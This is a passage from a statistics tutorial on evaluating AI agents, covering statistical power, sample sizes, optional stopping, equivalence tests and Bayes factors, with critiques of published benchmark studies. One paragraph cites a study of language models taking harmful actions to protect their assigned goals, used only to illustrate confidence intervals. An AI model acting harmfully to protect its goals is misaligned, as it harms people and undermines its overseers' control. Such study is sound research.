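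Researchers also need to decide which comparisons to correct together. In its main analysis, *ProbeAudit* (2026), which tests how AI systems choose scientific experiments, treats the nine conditions for each rival method as one family and applies Holm's correction within it. Four comparisons on another benchmark form a separate family, and only the tests that vary the budget, the number of mechanisms or the structure of the errors are labelled exploratory. The Wilcoxon tests use blocks of related tasks, not individual tasks, as the unit of analysis.

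UK AISI says its Bayesian models can compare many systems without such adjustments. Partial pooling offers some protection because it pulls extreme scores towards the average, which shrinks leads that are due to chance. But how much it protects depends on the prior, and the model isn't guaranteed to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%.

### Six models on 19 tasks

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used one-way ANOVA to compare models that had all attempted the same 19 tasks. It measured how similar an agent's ten runs of a task were in the order of the tools used and in the arguments passed to them, such as search terms and dates. The similarity of tool order differed significantly between models ($F = 3.52$, $p = 0.003$), but the similarity of arguments did not ($F = 1.61$, $p = 0.15$).

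The paper acknowledges that a mixed model would have suited the shared tasks better, but calls the simple ANOVA "conservative but adequate". That defence is sound for the order of tools. One-way ANOVA leaves the differences between tasks in the error, as it did for A and B, so a result that is significant anyway would probably have been stronger in a blocked analysis. The variances were also somewhat unequal, with the scores of the least consistent model, Llama 3.3 70B, spread about twice as widely as those of GPT-4o-mini, but this matters less because the models had equal numbers of tasks.

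The defence fails for the arguments, because a conservative test makes a significant result more convincing but a non-significant one less so. Ignoring the shared scenarios raised the p-value for A and B from 0.018 to 0.32, so there could also be a clear difference between models despite a p-value of 0.15. The paper instead concludes that tasks matter more than models and advises engineers to clarify their instructions before switching models.

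That advice rests on comparing two numbers on different scales. Arguments were 0.74 standard deviations less consistent on ambiguous tasks than on clear ones, while the choice of model accounted for 8% of the variance. But the reported t-value of 3.34 for ambiguity means that ambiguity also accounted for about 8%. Ambiguity may still matter more, because comparing several models produces a larger share of the variance by chance than comparing two kinds of task, but the two figures the advice compares don't show this on their own.

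Ignoring that the models shared the same tasks made the ANOVA's comparison of models conservative, but it made the test of ambiguity, which compares tasks, too lenient. Only four tasks were ambiguous, and the test treated each model's score on them as an independent observation. If two models' scores on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the t-value falls from 3.34 to about 2.1, and with 19 tasks the p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.05.

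The reported numbers also don't quite match the design. Six models on 19 tasks give 114 averages, and with that many, the two $F$ values imply that models account for 14% and 7% of the variance. The paper instead reports 15% and 8%, which fit seven models and 125 averages, and it gives 125 as the sample size of another analysis. So one of the models the paper says it excluded may have stayed in the data. The difference is too small to change any conclusion, but readers could have spotted it at once if the paper had printed the degrees of freedom beside each $F$.

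## How large a difference a small test can detect

Before the first run, an evaluator can calculate a test's power, which is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power. At 80%, the test will miss a difference of that size one time in five.

### Sample size for two success rates

Suppose two agents each make $n$ independent runs and have true success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the rates and $\bar p$ their average.

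1. If both agents had the success rate $\bar p$, the observed gap would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$. The gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors.
2. With the real rates, the observed gap varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]/n}$. In 80% of tests it comes out higher than $\delta$ minus 0.84 of these standard errors.
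3. The power is 80% if these two points coincide. Setting them equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 50% takes about 39 runs per agent. Detecting 70% against 50% takes about 93, and 60% against 50% takes about 388. The number of runs needed is roughly proportional to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the runs.

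The formula approximates the power of the uncorrected chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test is stricter, and a standard adjustment for this raises the first two figures to about 45 and 103.

With small samples, we can skip the approximation and list every possible pair of scores. Ten runs per agent give 121 pairs, and the power is the total probability of the pairs for which Fisher's test gives a significant result.

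| Runs per agent | 70% against 50% | 80% against 50% | 90% against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 20 | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| 40 | 37% | 75% | 98% |

With five runs each and true success rates of 70% and 50%, Fisher's test reports a difference slightly less often than an evaluator who ignored the results and declared one at random 5% of the time. The chi-squared test is less conservative, but even with ten runs each, it detects a difference between 80% and 50% only about 25% of the time.

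### More runs or more scenarios

If both agents attempt the same scenarios, the evaluator needs the variance of one agent's lead over the other. Miller gives a sample-size formula for this design. With $n$ scenarios and $T$ runs of each per agent, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/T + \sigma_B^2/T\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average lead to be detected, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the agents' variances between runs of the same scenario. The new quantity is $\omega^2$, the variance of the true lead from scenario to scenario. It is small if the same scenarios are hard for both agents, and zero if one agent is better by the same amount in every scenario. As before, the formula follows from the requirement that the true lead be 2.8 standard errors from zero for 80% power.

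Solving for $\delta$ instead gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true lead that a test of fixed size would detect with 80% power.

Miller's worked examples contain an arithmetic error. He supposes that two models' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\omega^2$ is $1/12 + 1/12 - 2/24 = 1/12$. Miller uses 1/9, and so concludes that detecting a three-point lead takes 969 questions if there is no variation between answers, when the correct number is 727.

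In Miller's second example, a test has 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 points with the correct $\omega^2$. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites the fall from 13.2 to 7.5 as a measured result, but Miller calculated it from assumed variances.

Even more scenarios are needed when some of them share a source. Miller adjusts for this with clustered variances, and the required number of scenarios grows by about the design effect. With four scenarios per source and a correlation of 0.2 between one agent's leads over the other on them, that means 60% more scenarios. The correlations Qiu measured are only a rough guide here because they are between scores, and difficulty that both agents share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

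In the running example, the estimate of $\omega^2$ from A's eight leads is zero, but eight scenarios are too few to trust it. The table below therefore assumes that the true lead has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios. It also assumes that leads are normally distributed and that each agent has a variance between runs of 0.125, as in the data. The test is a two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level. Its power is calculated from the noncentral t distribution, which the t statistic follows when there is a real difference.

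| Scenarios | Runs of each | Runs per agent | Power, 20-point lead | Power, 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 15% | 8% |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 37% | 13% |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 55% | 18% |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 63% | 21% |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 63% | 21% |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | over 99% | 68% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | over 99% | 96% |

Forty runs spread over 40 scenarios give a test the same power as 400 runs spread over eight. Even with unlimited runs, a test with eight scenarios would detect a 20-point lead only 68% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 20 scenarios with five runs each, or 59 scenarios with one run each. The second design needs 59 runs instead of 100, but it requires building 39 more scenarios.

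All of this depends on the assumed $\omega^2$. If A's lead were the same on every scenario, the design with eight scenarios and five runs would have 58% power, and more runs could raise that to nearly 100%.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) reports the same limit in a real experiment. Language models revised their own harness (the control code that runs them) on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, in 27 separate lineages. The change in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points across lineages, which gave the study 80% power to detect an average change of about 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats would lower this detectable change only to about 5.9 points if scores vary between repeats as much as they did for the one harness where this was measured, but to about 2.1 points if they vary twice as much. The advice to add lineages rather than repeats therefore depends on a variance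 that the study mostly had to assume. Detecting a change of about three points would take 126 lineages, which would cost about $85,000 at $671 each.

### Planning by simulation

Many designs have no ready formula. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation, which works for almost any test:

1. Choose the statistical test and the number of scenarios and runs.
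2. Write down a process that could generate the results. For two agents, it might draw a difficulty and a lead for each scenario, turn them into two success rates, and then draw the runs.
3. Generate thousands of data sets with the assumed lead and run the test on each.
4. Count the share that are significant in the right direction. This is the power.

They checked such forecasts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with a public leaderboard. Using results on a separate validation set, they predicted that 19 of 143 submissions had at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best. Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set.

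The true difference is the hardest input to choose. Jarmak advises using the smallest improvement that would change the decision, such as the gain that would justify a more expensive agent, and writing it down before seeing the results. The lead seen in a small pilot is a poor basis for planning, because a pilot that looks promising enough to follow up has probably overestimated the true difference. A pilot is more useful for estimating variance, though the estimate from a small one can easily be wrong too.

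### Why detected differences are too large

With ten runs per agent, Fisher's test can't reach significance unless the agents differ by at least five successes, or 50 percentage points. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, every significant result therefore overstates the 20-point gap by a factor of at least 2.5. The average observed gap among significant results is 62 points, 3.1 times the true gap. With forty runs per agent, that average falls to about 31 points, which is still 1.6 times the true gap.

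Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call it a Type M error, for magnitude, when a statistically significant estimate exaggerates the true effect. Their exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A Type S error, for sign, is a significant estimate in the wrong direction.

For normally distributed estimates, the exaggeration ratio and the rate of sign errors depend only on power. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives a ratio of 1.58 at 40% power. Sign errors become a problem below 10% power.

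When Fisher's test compares agents with success rates of 70% and 50% on ten runs each, its power is only 5%. In the normal model, more than a quarter of significant results would have the wrong sign at that power, but here only 0.6% do. The power is low mainly because a significant result requires a gap of at least five successes, and the worse agent rarely wins by that much. An evaluator can therefore trust the direction of a significant result here much more than its size.

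Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% of the time ($p = 0.015$). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one percentage point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average. The calculation requires a plausible effect from outside the study, because using the observed eight points would have made the survey look adequate.

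In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens et al. (2026) consider these concepts more useful for teaching than for designing or interpreting studies. They prefer that researchers report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that could have been significant, or correct the estimate for bias. For sign errors, they recommend testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. The critical effect size is easier to use for small agent tests because calculating it doesn't require a guess about the true gap. With ten runs each, it is 50 points.

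Card and colleagues had found the same problem in language research before anyone tested agents this way. They looked at GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and estimated the improvement over the best system that each could detect with 80% power:

| Test set | Items | Detectable improvement | Average improvement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
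| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

The best system already scored 94.5% on WNLI, so a new system would have needed at least 99.8% for the improvement to be detectable. The expected improvement gave adequate power in only 46% of the published comparisons collected.

In another of their examples, a new model scores two points higher than an old one on 500 items, and the two agree on 90% of items. McNemar's test then has a power of about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain 1.9 times. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80%, and significant results exaggerate the gain only 1.1 times. Testing on 500 items would also give enough power if the models agreed on 97.5% of them, because fewer disagreements would obscure the gain.

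A large lead in a small test can disappear when the test is repeated. Jarmak built a tool that turns a repository's past changes into tasks for coding agents, and in one test on five tasks, one configuration led another by an average of 0.054. A single task, on which the lead was 0.300, contributed 0.060 to that average, more than the entire lead. When Jarmak ran every task three times with each configuration, the average lead fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The lead on that one task, which had come from one unusually low score, fell to zero.

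### Nine runs for two points

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each agent has to go through SWE-bench Verified to detect a given improvement. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next, their formula is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

These are the numbers of passes per agent for 80% power at the 5% level, with the smallest, median and largest spreads they observed:

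| Improvement | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median spread, detecting a two-point gain takes nine passes through 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36 passes.

The table covers only variation between runs of the same 500 tasks. After nine passes, an evaluator may know that one agent is two points better on SWE-bench Verified, but the choice of tasks could still account for the difference.

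The formula also assumes that the evaluator already knows $\sigma$. The spread can't be estimated from one pass per agent, so an entry of 1 is safe only if the spread comes from earlier passes by similar agents. At the median spread, the table lists two passes per agent for a five-point gain, but a t-test that estimates the spread from those four scores would detect the gain only about 45% of the time. With nine passes per agent, estimating the spread lowers the power for a two-point gain only from 80% to about 76%.

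If only the eight scenarios in the invented example matter, we can apply the formula to them. With a between-run variance of 0.125, a single pass has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.125/8}$, or 12.5 points. Detecting a 20-point gap then takes seven passes per agent. A and B made five each, which gives a power of about 72%, compared with 37% for a conclusion about scenarios in general under the settings above.

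### How much of a benchmark preserves its verdict

Huang replayed finished benchmarks for many pairs of agents. He revealed the tasks in random orders and checked when a partial set was enough to reach the same verdict as the full set.

Huang's main rule resamples the tasks seen so far and gives a verdict only if at least 95% of the resamples agree with it. Those tasks must also cover every group, such as every software repository, roughly in proportion. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved. He counted a share of the tasks as enough if no more than 5% of verdicts were wrong in either direction, no more than 5% came before the groups were covered, and no more than 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved.

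The share depends on the benchmark and on how large a lead counts as better:

| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, 585 tasks | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench, 278 tasks | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified, about 500 tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite, about 300 tasks | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

Wrong verdicts were seldom the reason the shares were high. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the rule met the error targets but left 94% of comparisons unresolved, so an evaluator who saw only the error rate would have thought a quarter was enough. Running the cheapest tasks first also failed. On τ-bench, a quarter of the tasks chosen this way cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but they never covered all the groups and led to several wrong verdicts.

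Huang's shares don't measure power. Suppose A solves 151 of 300 tasks and B solves 150. The finished benchmark ranks A higher, and a partial run counts as correct if it does too, although a one-task lead is almost no evidence of a real difference. By this standard a complete benchmark is always right, even if it has only eight tasks. Power concerns an unobserved true difference, one that would persist with new runs or new tasks. Huang says that his results describe only the finished records and that claims about future tasks need a different model. AppWorld's 15% is about 88 tasks, but that doesn't mean 88 tasks are enough for a new comparison.

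### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding a few runs and testing again after a p-value of 0.08, and stopping only when the result is significant, raises the risk of a false positive. If the agents are equally good, each new test is another chance to find a significant difference by luck.

Suppose two equally good agents attempt the same new scenarios and are compared with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the discordant scenarios, where one agent succeeds and the other fails. Testing once, after 20 discordant scenarios, gives a false positive 4.1% of the time. Testing after every discordant scenario up to the 20th, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the false positive rate to 10.7%, and the rate already exceeds 5% by the ninth discordant scenario.

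Repeated testing raises the false-positive rate more for tests whose rate is the full 5% when run once. If normally distributed data arrive in equal batches and the accumulated data are tested after each one, the false-positive rate is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is certain eventually.

Sequential designs allow repeated testing by making each test stricter. In 1977, Stuart Pocock worked out a single threshold for trials that check their results after each equal batch of patients. With five checks, a result counts as significant if the p-value at any check is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The maximum sample has to be about 23% larger than in a trial with one test to have the same power, but a trial of an effective treatment will often stop early. The evaluator has to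 fix the number of checks in advance. With very few runs, the normal approximation fails, and a cruder but safe alternative is to use an exact test with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of planned checks.

E-values remove the need to plan the checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. For example, the evaluator starts with $1 and bets on A at each discordant scenario. The stake grows by half whenever A wins and shrinks by half whenever B wins. If the agents are equally good, the expected value never changes:

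$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 1.$$

The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. This limit comes from Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes as a sequential extension of Markov's inequality. The evaluator can therefore check the winnings after every scenario, stop at any time, and reject the null hypothesis if the winnings reach $20.

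This freedom reduces power. With the bet above, A would have to win eight discordant scenarios to reach $20, or ten if B wins one, so an eight-scenario test can reach $20 only if A wins every scenario. A one-sided exact McNemar test planned for five discordant scenarios is significant if A wins all five. The betting method suits tests that keep growing, or ones where the tester picks each new case after seeing the last. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses it for such audits.

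According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, avoid the problem only with certain priors and hypotheses. Some researchers, however, believe that Bayesian methods avoid it altogether.

Another kind of rule stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough, whichever agent is ahead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a package from the UK AI Security Institute that stops once a 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five points. Pilditch tested it on nine combinations of benchmark, model and scoring, most with 200 items run ten times each. The rule would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the scores at the stopping point differed from those on the full set of runs by 0.6 points on average.

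Stopping a test once the interval is narrow enough removes the incentive to keep testing until one agent appears better. But an early streak of failures can still end a pass-or-fail test too soon, because the interval is narrower near 0% and 100%. Pilditch's package therefore stops less readily when the measured success rate is below 1%, where one rare success may matter a great deal.

His comparison with full runs also used the same items, so it doesn't test how well the early scores predict performance on other items. With eight scenarios, the rule could not produce a narrow interval for performance on scenarios in general, because Agent A's standard error stays above 11 points however many runs it makes. The package would instead use its fallback, which stops sampling when the interval no longer shrinks.

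## What a non-significant result shows

Suppose agent A solves eight of ten scenarios, agent B solves five of ten different ones, and the p-value is 0.16. An evaluator who then reports "no difference between the agents" is reasoning roughly like this:

1. The test did not find a significant difference.
2. If the agents differed, the test would have found a significant difference.
3. Therefore the agents do not differ.

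A non-significant result doesn't show that two success rates are equal, because the test can miss a real difference. If the true rates are 80% and 50%, a chi-squared test with ten runs each misses the difference about three times in four. With 40 independent runs each, Fisher's test detects a difference between 90% and 50% almost every time, so a non-significant result is good evidence against a gap that wide. It is still weak evidence against a gap of 20 points.

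No amount of data can rule out every difference, however small. Schmidt (2025) points out in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* that proving exact equality would take an unbiased, infinitely precise estimate. A test can at most support the claim that any difference is smaller than some stated size.

Medical researchers have for decades mistaken non-significant results for evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported calculation showed that it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if the treatments differed by an amount that mattered to patients. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included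 differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack were significant. Together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognise this because most of the individual trials looked "negative".

### The interval for the difference

A confidence interval for the difference shows which gaps the data have ruled out. For two small sets of independent runs, Newcombe's hybrid score interval builds it from the two agents' Wilson intervals. If $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the observed rates, and $l$ and $u$ are the Wilson limits, the interval for A's lead runs from

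$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B) - \sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}$$

to

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B) + \sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

The Wilson limits are 49% and 94% for eight out of ten, and 24% and 76% for five out of ten. Newcombe's method combines these limits into an interval of −11 to +60 points for A's lead. The results are therefore consistent with anything from B being somewhat better to A being far better. The normal approximation gives −10 to +70, but Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals contain the true difference much too rarely in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian interval and consider Newcombe's harder to implement, though Newcombe's takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

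In the running example, one-way ANOVA gave a p-value of 0.32 and an interval from −21 to +61 points, which is also compatible with almost anything. The sign-flip test was non-significant too, with a p-value of 0.0625, but its interval is 0 to 40 points. We find this interval by subtracting a supposed average lead from A's lead on every scenario, running the test on what remains, and keeping every supposed lead that the test does not reject at the 0.05 level. If the leads vary symmetrically around their average, the data are compatible with a tie or a large advantage for A, but hardly with an advantage for B, so "no significant difference" would be a misleading summary.

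A result can also be significant for the scenarios tested but not for scenarios in general. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compares how often models act harmfully in different test environments, using 94 conflicts between a goal and a harm. For those 94 conflicts, the share of harmful outcomes fell significantly in both comparisons. The intervals that allow for other conflicts are wider, from −42 to +6 points and from −51 to +1, and both include zero. The paper concludes that the fall holds for these conflicts, "but not necessarily for other goals and harms", rather than that there was no fall.

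### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An evaluator who wants to show that two agents are about equally good has to reverse the usual test. The null hypothesis becomes that the agents differ by at least an equivalence margin, $\Delta$, the largest difference that would still count as unimportant. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests:

1. Fix $\Delta$ before seeing the data.
2. Test the hypothesis that A's lead is $\Delta$ or more, at the 5% level.
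3. Test the hypothesis that B's lead is $\Delta$ or more, also at the 5% level.
4. Conclude that the agents are equivalent only if both tests reject.

The agents count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses 5%. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, credit Donald Schuirmann with demonstrating this shortcut in 1987.

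A non-inferiority test is one-sided, so it suits a team that only wants to know whether the cheaper agent is not much worse and would accept it if it were better.

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, because significance and equivalence are separate questions. Schmidt gives the hypothetical example of a drug that raises the risk of bleeding by 15%, with an interval from 6% to 24%. The increase is significant because the whole interval is above zero, but it is too small to matter if the margin is 25%, because the whole interval is also below that.

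#### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on the decision the test will inform. Suppose agent A costs $5 a run, agent B costs $1, and each failed run costs $40 of somebody's time. Switching to B saves $4 a run, which pays for one extra failure in every ten runs. The margin is therefore 10 percentage points.

In the running example, the paired t-test gives a 90% interval of 8 to 32 points for A's lead. The upper end is far above 10, so the team cannot conclude that B is good enough to switch to. If the team had relied on the one-way ANOVA's p-value of 0.32, it might have switched.

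Medical researchers often set margins from earlier trials so that a new treatment keeps a chosen part of the old one's benefit, and the same idea works for agents. If A is known to beat a simple script by at least 20 points, a margin of 10 points ensures that its replacement keeps at least half of that lead. But a team that replaces its agent five times, each time accepting a loss just under 10 points, could lose nearly 50 points without failing a test. The team should also compare each new agent with the original.

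#### How many runs it takes

Suppose both agents truly have a success rate of $p$. The number of independent runs per agent that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% tests. The 1.28 allows a 10% risk of failing at each end, or 20% in total. A non-inferiority test can fail at only one end, so 0.84 replaces 1.28. With a success rate of 70%, the numbers are as follows:

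| Margin | Runs per agent, equivalence | Runs per agent, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 65 |
| 10 points | 360 | 260 |
| 5 points | 1,440 | 1,040 |

Ruling out a 10-point difference between two equally good agents takes about 260 runs per agent, about as many as detecting a difference of that size. If agent B is really three points worse than agent A, showing that it is less than 10 points worse takes about 540 runs per agent.

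Using the same scenarios for both agents helps, as in an ordinary test. Under the earlier planning assumptions, where one agent's lead over the other has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, ruling out a 10-point margin takes about 77 scenarios with five runs each. With eight scenarios and five runs each, the smallest margin the evaluator has an 80% chance of ruling out is about 35 points, so a test of that size can almost never show that two agents are equally good in any useful sense.

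### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers try to interpret a non-significant result by calculating the test's power, assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. For eight successes against five, this "observed power" is 29%. A low figure is supposed to mean that the test was too weak, and a high one to mean that the null hypothesis is probably true.

Hoenig and Heisey show that calculating observed power adds nothing, because the p-value completely determines it. In an ordinary two-sided test based on the normal curve, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, 0.16 gives 29% and 0.71 gives 7%. A clearly non-significant result therefore always has low observed power, however many runs the study had. Schmidt compares two medical results that have the same p-value (0.71) and observed power (7%) but very different intervals. One interval runs from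 a 61% fall in risk to a 91% rise, while the other rules out any change of more than 1%.

The usual reading of observed power also gets the evidence backwards. Of two non-significant results, the one with the smaller p-value has the higher observed power, so it would count as better evidence that there is no difference, even though it is worse evidence by any normal reading of p-values.

Calculating power for a difference chosen in advance is more sensible, but it is still a poor way to interpret a result. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, rescaled here to percentage points, an agent leads by 20 points with a standard error of 10.3. The result is just short of significance, and the confidence interval runs from about 0 to 40. The result therefore doesn't rule out a lead of 40 points, even though the test had 97% power to detect one.

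Requiring high power and a non-significant result is also a bad test of equivalence, because it becomes stricter as the estimate becomes more precise. With a margin of 10 points and a standard error of 3 points, the power to detect a 10-point difference is about 90%, and an observed gap of up to 5.9 points would count as equivalence. With a standard error of 1 point, only a gap below 2 points would count. An observed gap of 3 points would then fail, even though its 95% confidence interval, from 1 to 5 points, lies well inside the margin. The two one-sided tests accept gaps of up to 5.1 points when the standard error is 3 points and up to 8.4 when it is 1 point.

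Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) rightly objects that critics have been too sweeping, since a power calculation made after the data came in is not automatically invalid. If the assumed difference comes from outside the study, as Gelman and Carlin recommend, the calculation describes the design and can help in planning the next test. It still doesn't replace the interval as a summary of what the data rule out.

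### Posterior probabilities and Bayes factors

A Bayesian analysis can estimate how likely it is that A is better, which is what people usually want a p-value to tell them. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many pairs of success rates from the two agents' posterior distributions and counting how often A's is higher. With uniform priors and scores of eight and five out of ten, the probability that A is better is 91%. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.16 from the same data.

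This probability depends on the prior. If the evaluator expects agents of this kind to succeed about 70% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of ten earlier runs, the probability falls to 85%. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the results depend mainly on the data, and they warn that more specific priors can be hard to justify.

A probability near 50% that one agent is better does not mean that the agents are equal, because the probability is also 50% before anyone has run a test. To assess equality, the evaluator needs to calculate the probability that the difference lies within the margin. Under a uniform prior, the chance that two agents are within 10 points of each other is 19%. After scores of eight and five out of ten, it is 17%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about whether the agents are close. If both agents solve seven out of ten, it rises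 to 41%, but a difference of more than 10 points is still more likely than not.

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that the agents share a success rate, and the other is that their rates are independent, with a uniform prior on every rate. The probability of scoring eight and five is 0.0070 under the first hypothesis and 0.0083 under the second. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.2 in favour of a difference, which is practically no evidence either way. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can distinguish weak evidence from evidence that the rates are equal.

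If each agent succeeds seven times out of ten, the Bayes factor is 2.1 in favour of equal success rates. An evaluator who thought equal and unequal rates were equally likely beforehand would now give equality a probability of 68%. One who gave equality only a 10% chance would now give it 19%. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior for the success rates. With a prior centred on 70%, it falls to 1.2, because unrelated agents would then often get similar scores. An evaluator who reports a Bayes factor should therefore report the priors and show how the answer changes under others. Since two different agents almost certainly don't have exactly the same success rate, the probability that their rates are within a chosen margin of each other is usually more useful than the probability that they are equal.

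### Two published findings of no difference

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures. With one set of control code, it solved 63.5% of tasks at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0. They report no significant difference and explain that the 0.3-point gap is well within the noise, given standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points.

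Those standard deviations describe single passes, and averages over ten passes are much steadier. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1^2}{10}+\frac{1.6^2}{10}} = 0.61 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to +1.6 points. By the paper's reasoning, a difference of 1.4 points would also have been within the noise, but it would have been significant.

The correct calculation strengthens the finding. Bjarnason and colleagues treat two points as the smallest improvement that ten passes can reliably detect. With a two-point margin, the two temperatures are equivalent for this agent on these tasks, because the 90% interval runs from −0.8 to +1.4. With the other set of control code, the difference was 0.5 points and the 90% interval was also within two points. However, nobody fixed the margin in advance, and the evidence would not show equivalence with a one-point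 margin. The result also doesn't show that temperature is unimportant for other models. DeepSWE-preview, for example, did much worse at temperature 0 than at its recommended 1.0.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, reports an apparently perfect match between the language model Llama 3 and a fixed script in planning a simulated robot arm's movements. The arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a target zone while the experimenter introduced faults such as delayed sensor data, a slipping grip or targets out of reach. Excluding a fault that corrupted the model's written output, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 matched pairs of runs. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1, and Joy concludes that the model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under these faults.

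McNemar's test always gives a p-value of 1 when there are no discordant pairs, however many pairs there are, so the p-value adds no information here. The 60 pairs were also not independent. They all used one task with the block in a fixed position, and the model ran at temperature 0. They came from 11 combinations of fault and intensity, three of which were effectively the same because the sensor delay never exceeded half a second whatever the setting. Sixty independent pairs without a disagreement would have been good evidence, because they would have limited the true rate of disagreement to about 5%, by the same calculation as for runs without failures.

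Most of the faults also took effect after planning had ended. The two planners shared random seeds, so the grip slipped in the same runs for both, and every run with a slip failed. Out-of-reach targets made success impossible for both planners. From the description, the planner seems to have faced only two scenes, one with the block's true position and one with a position 2.5 centimetres too high.

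| What counts as one test | Number | Upper limit on the rate of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 60 | 5% |
| Combinations of fault and intensity | 11 | 24% |
| Combinations that really differed | 9 | 28% |
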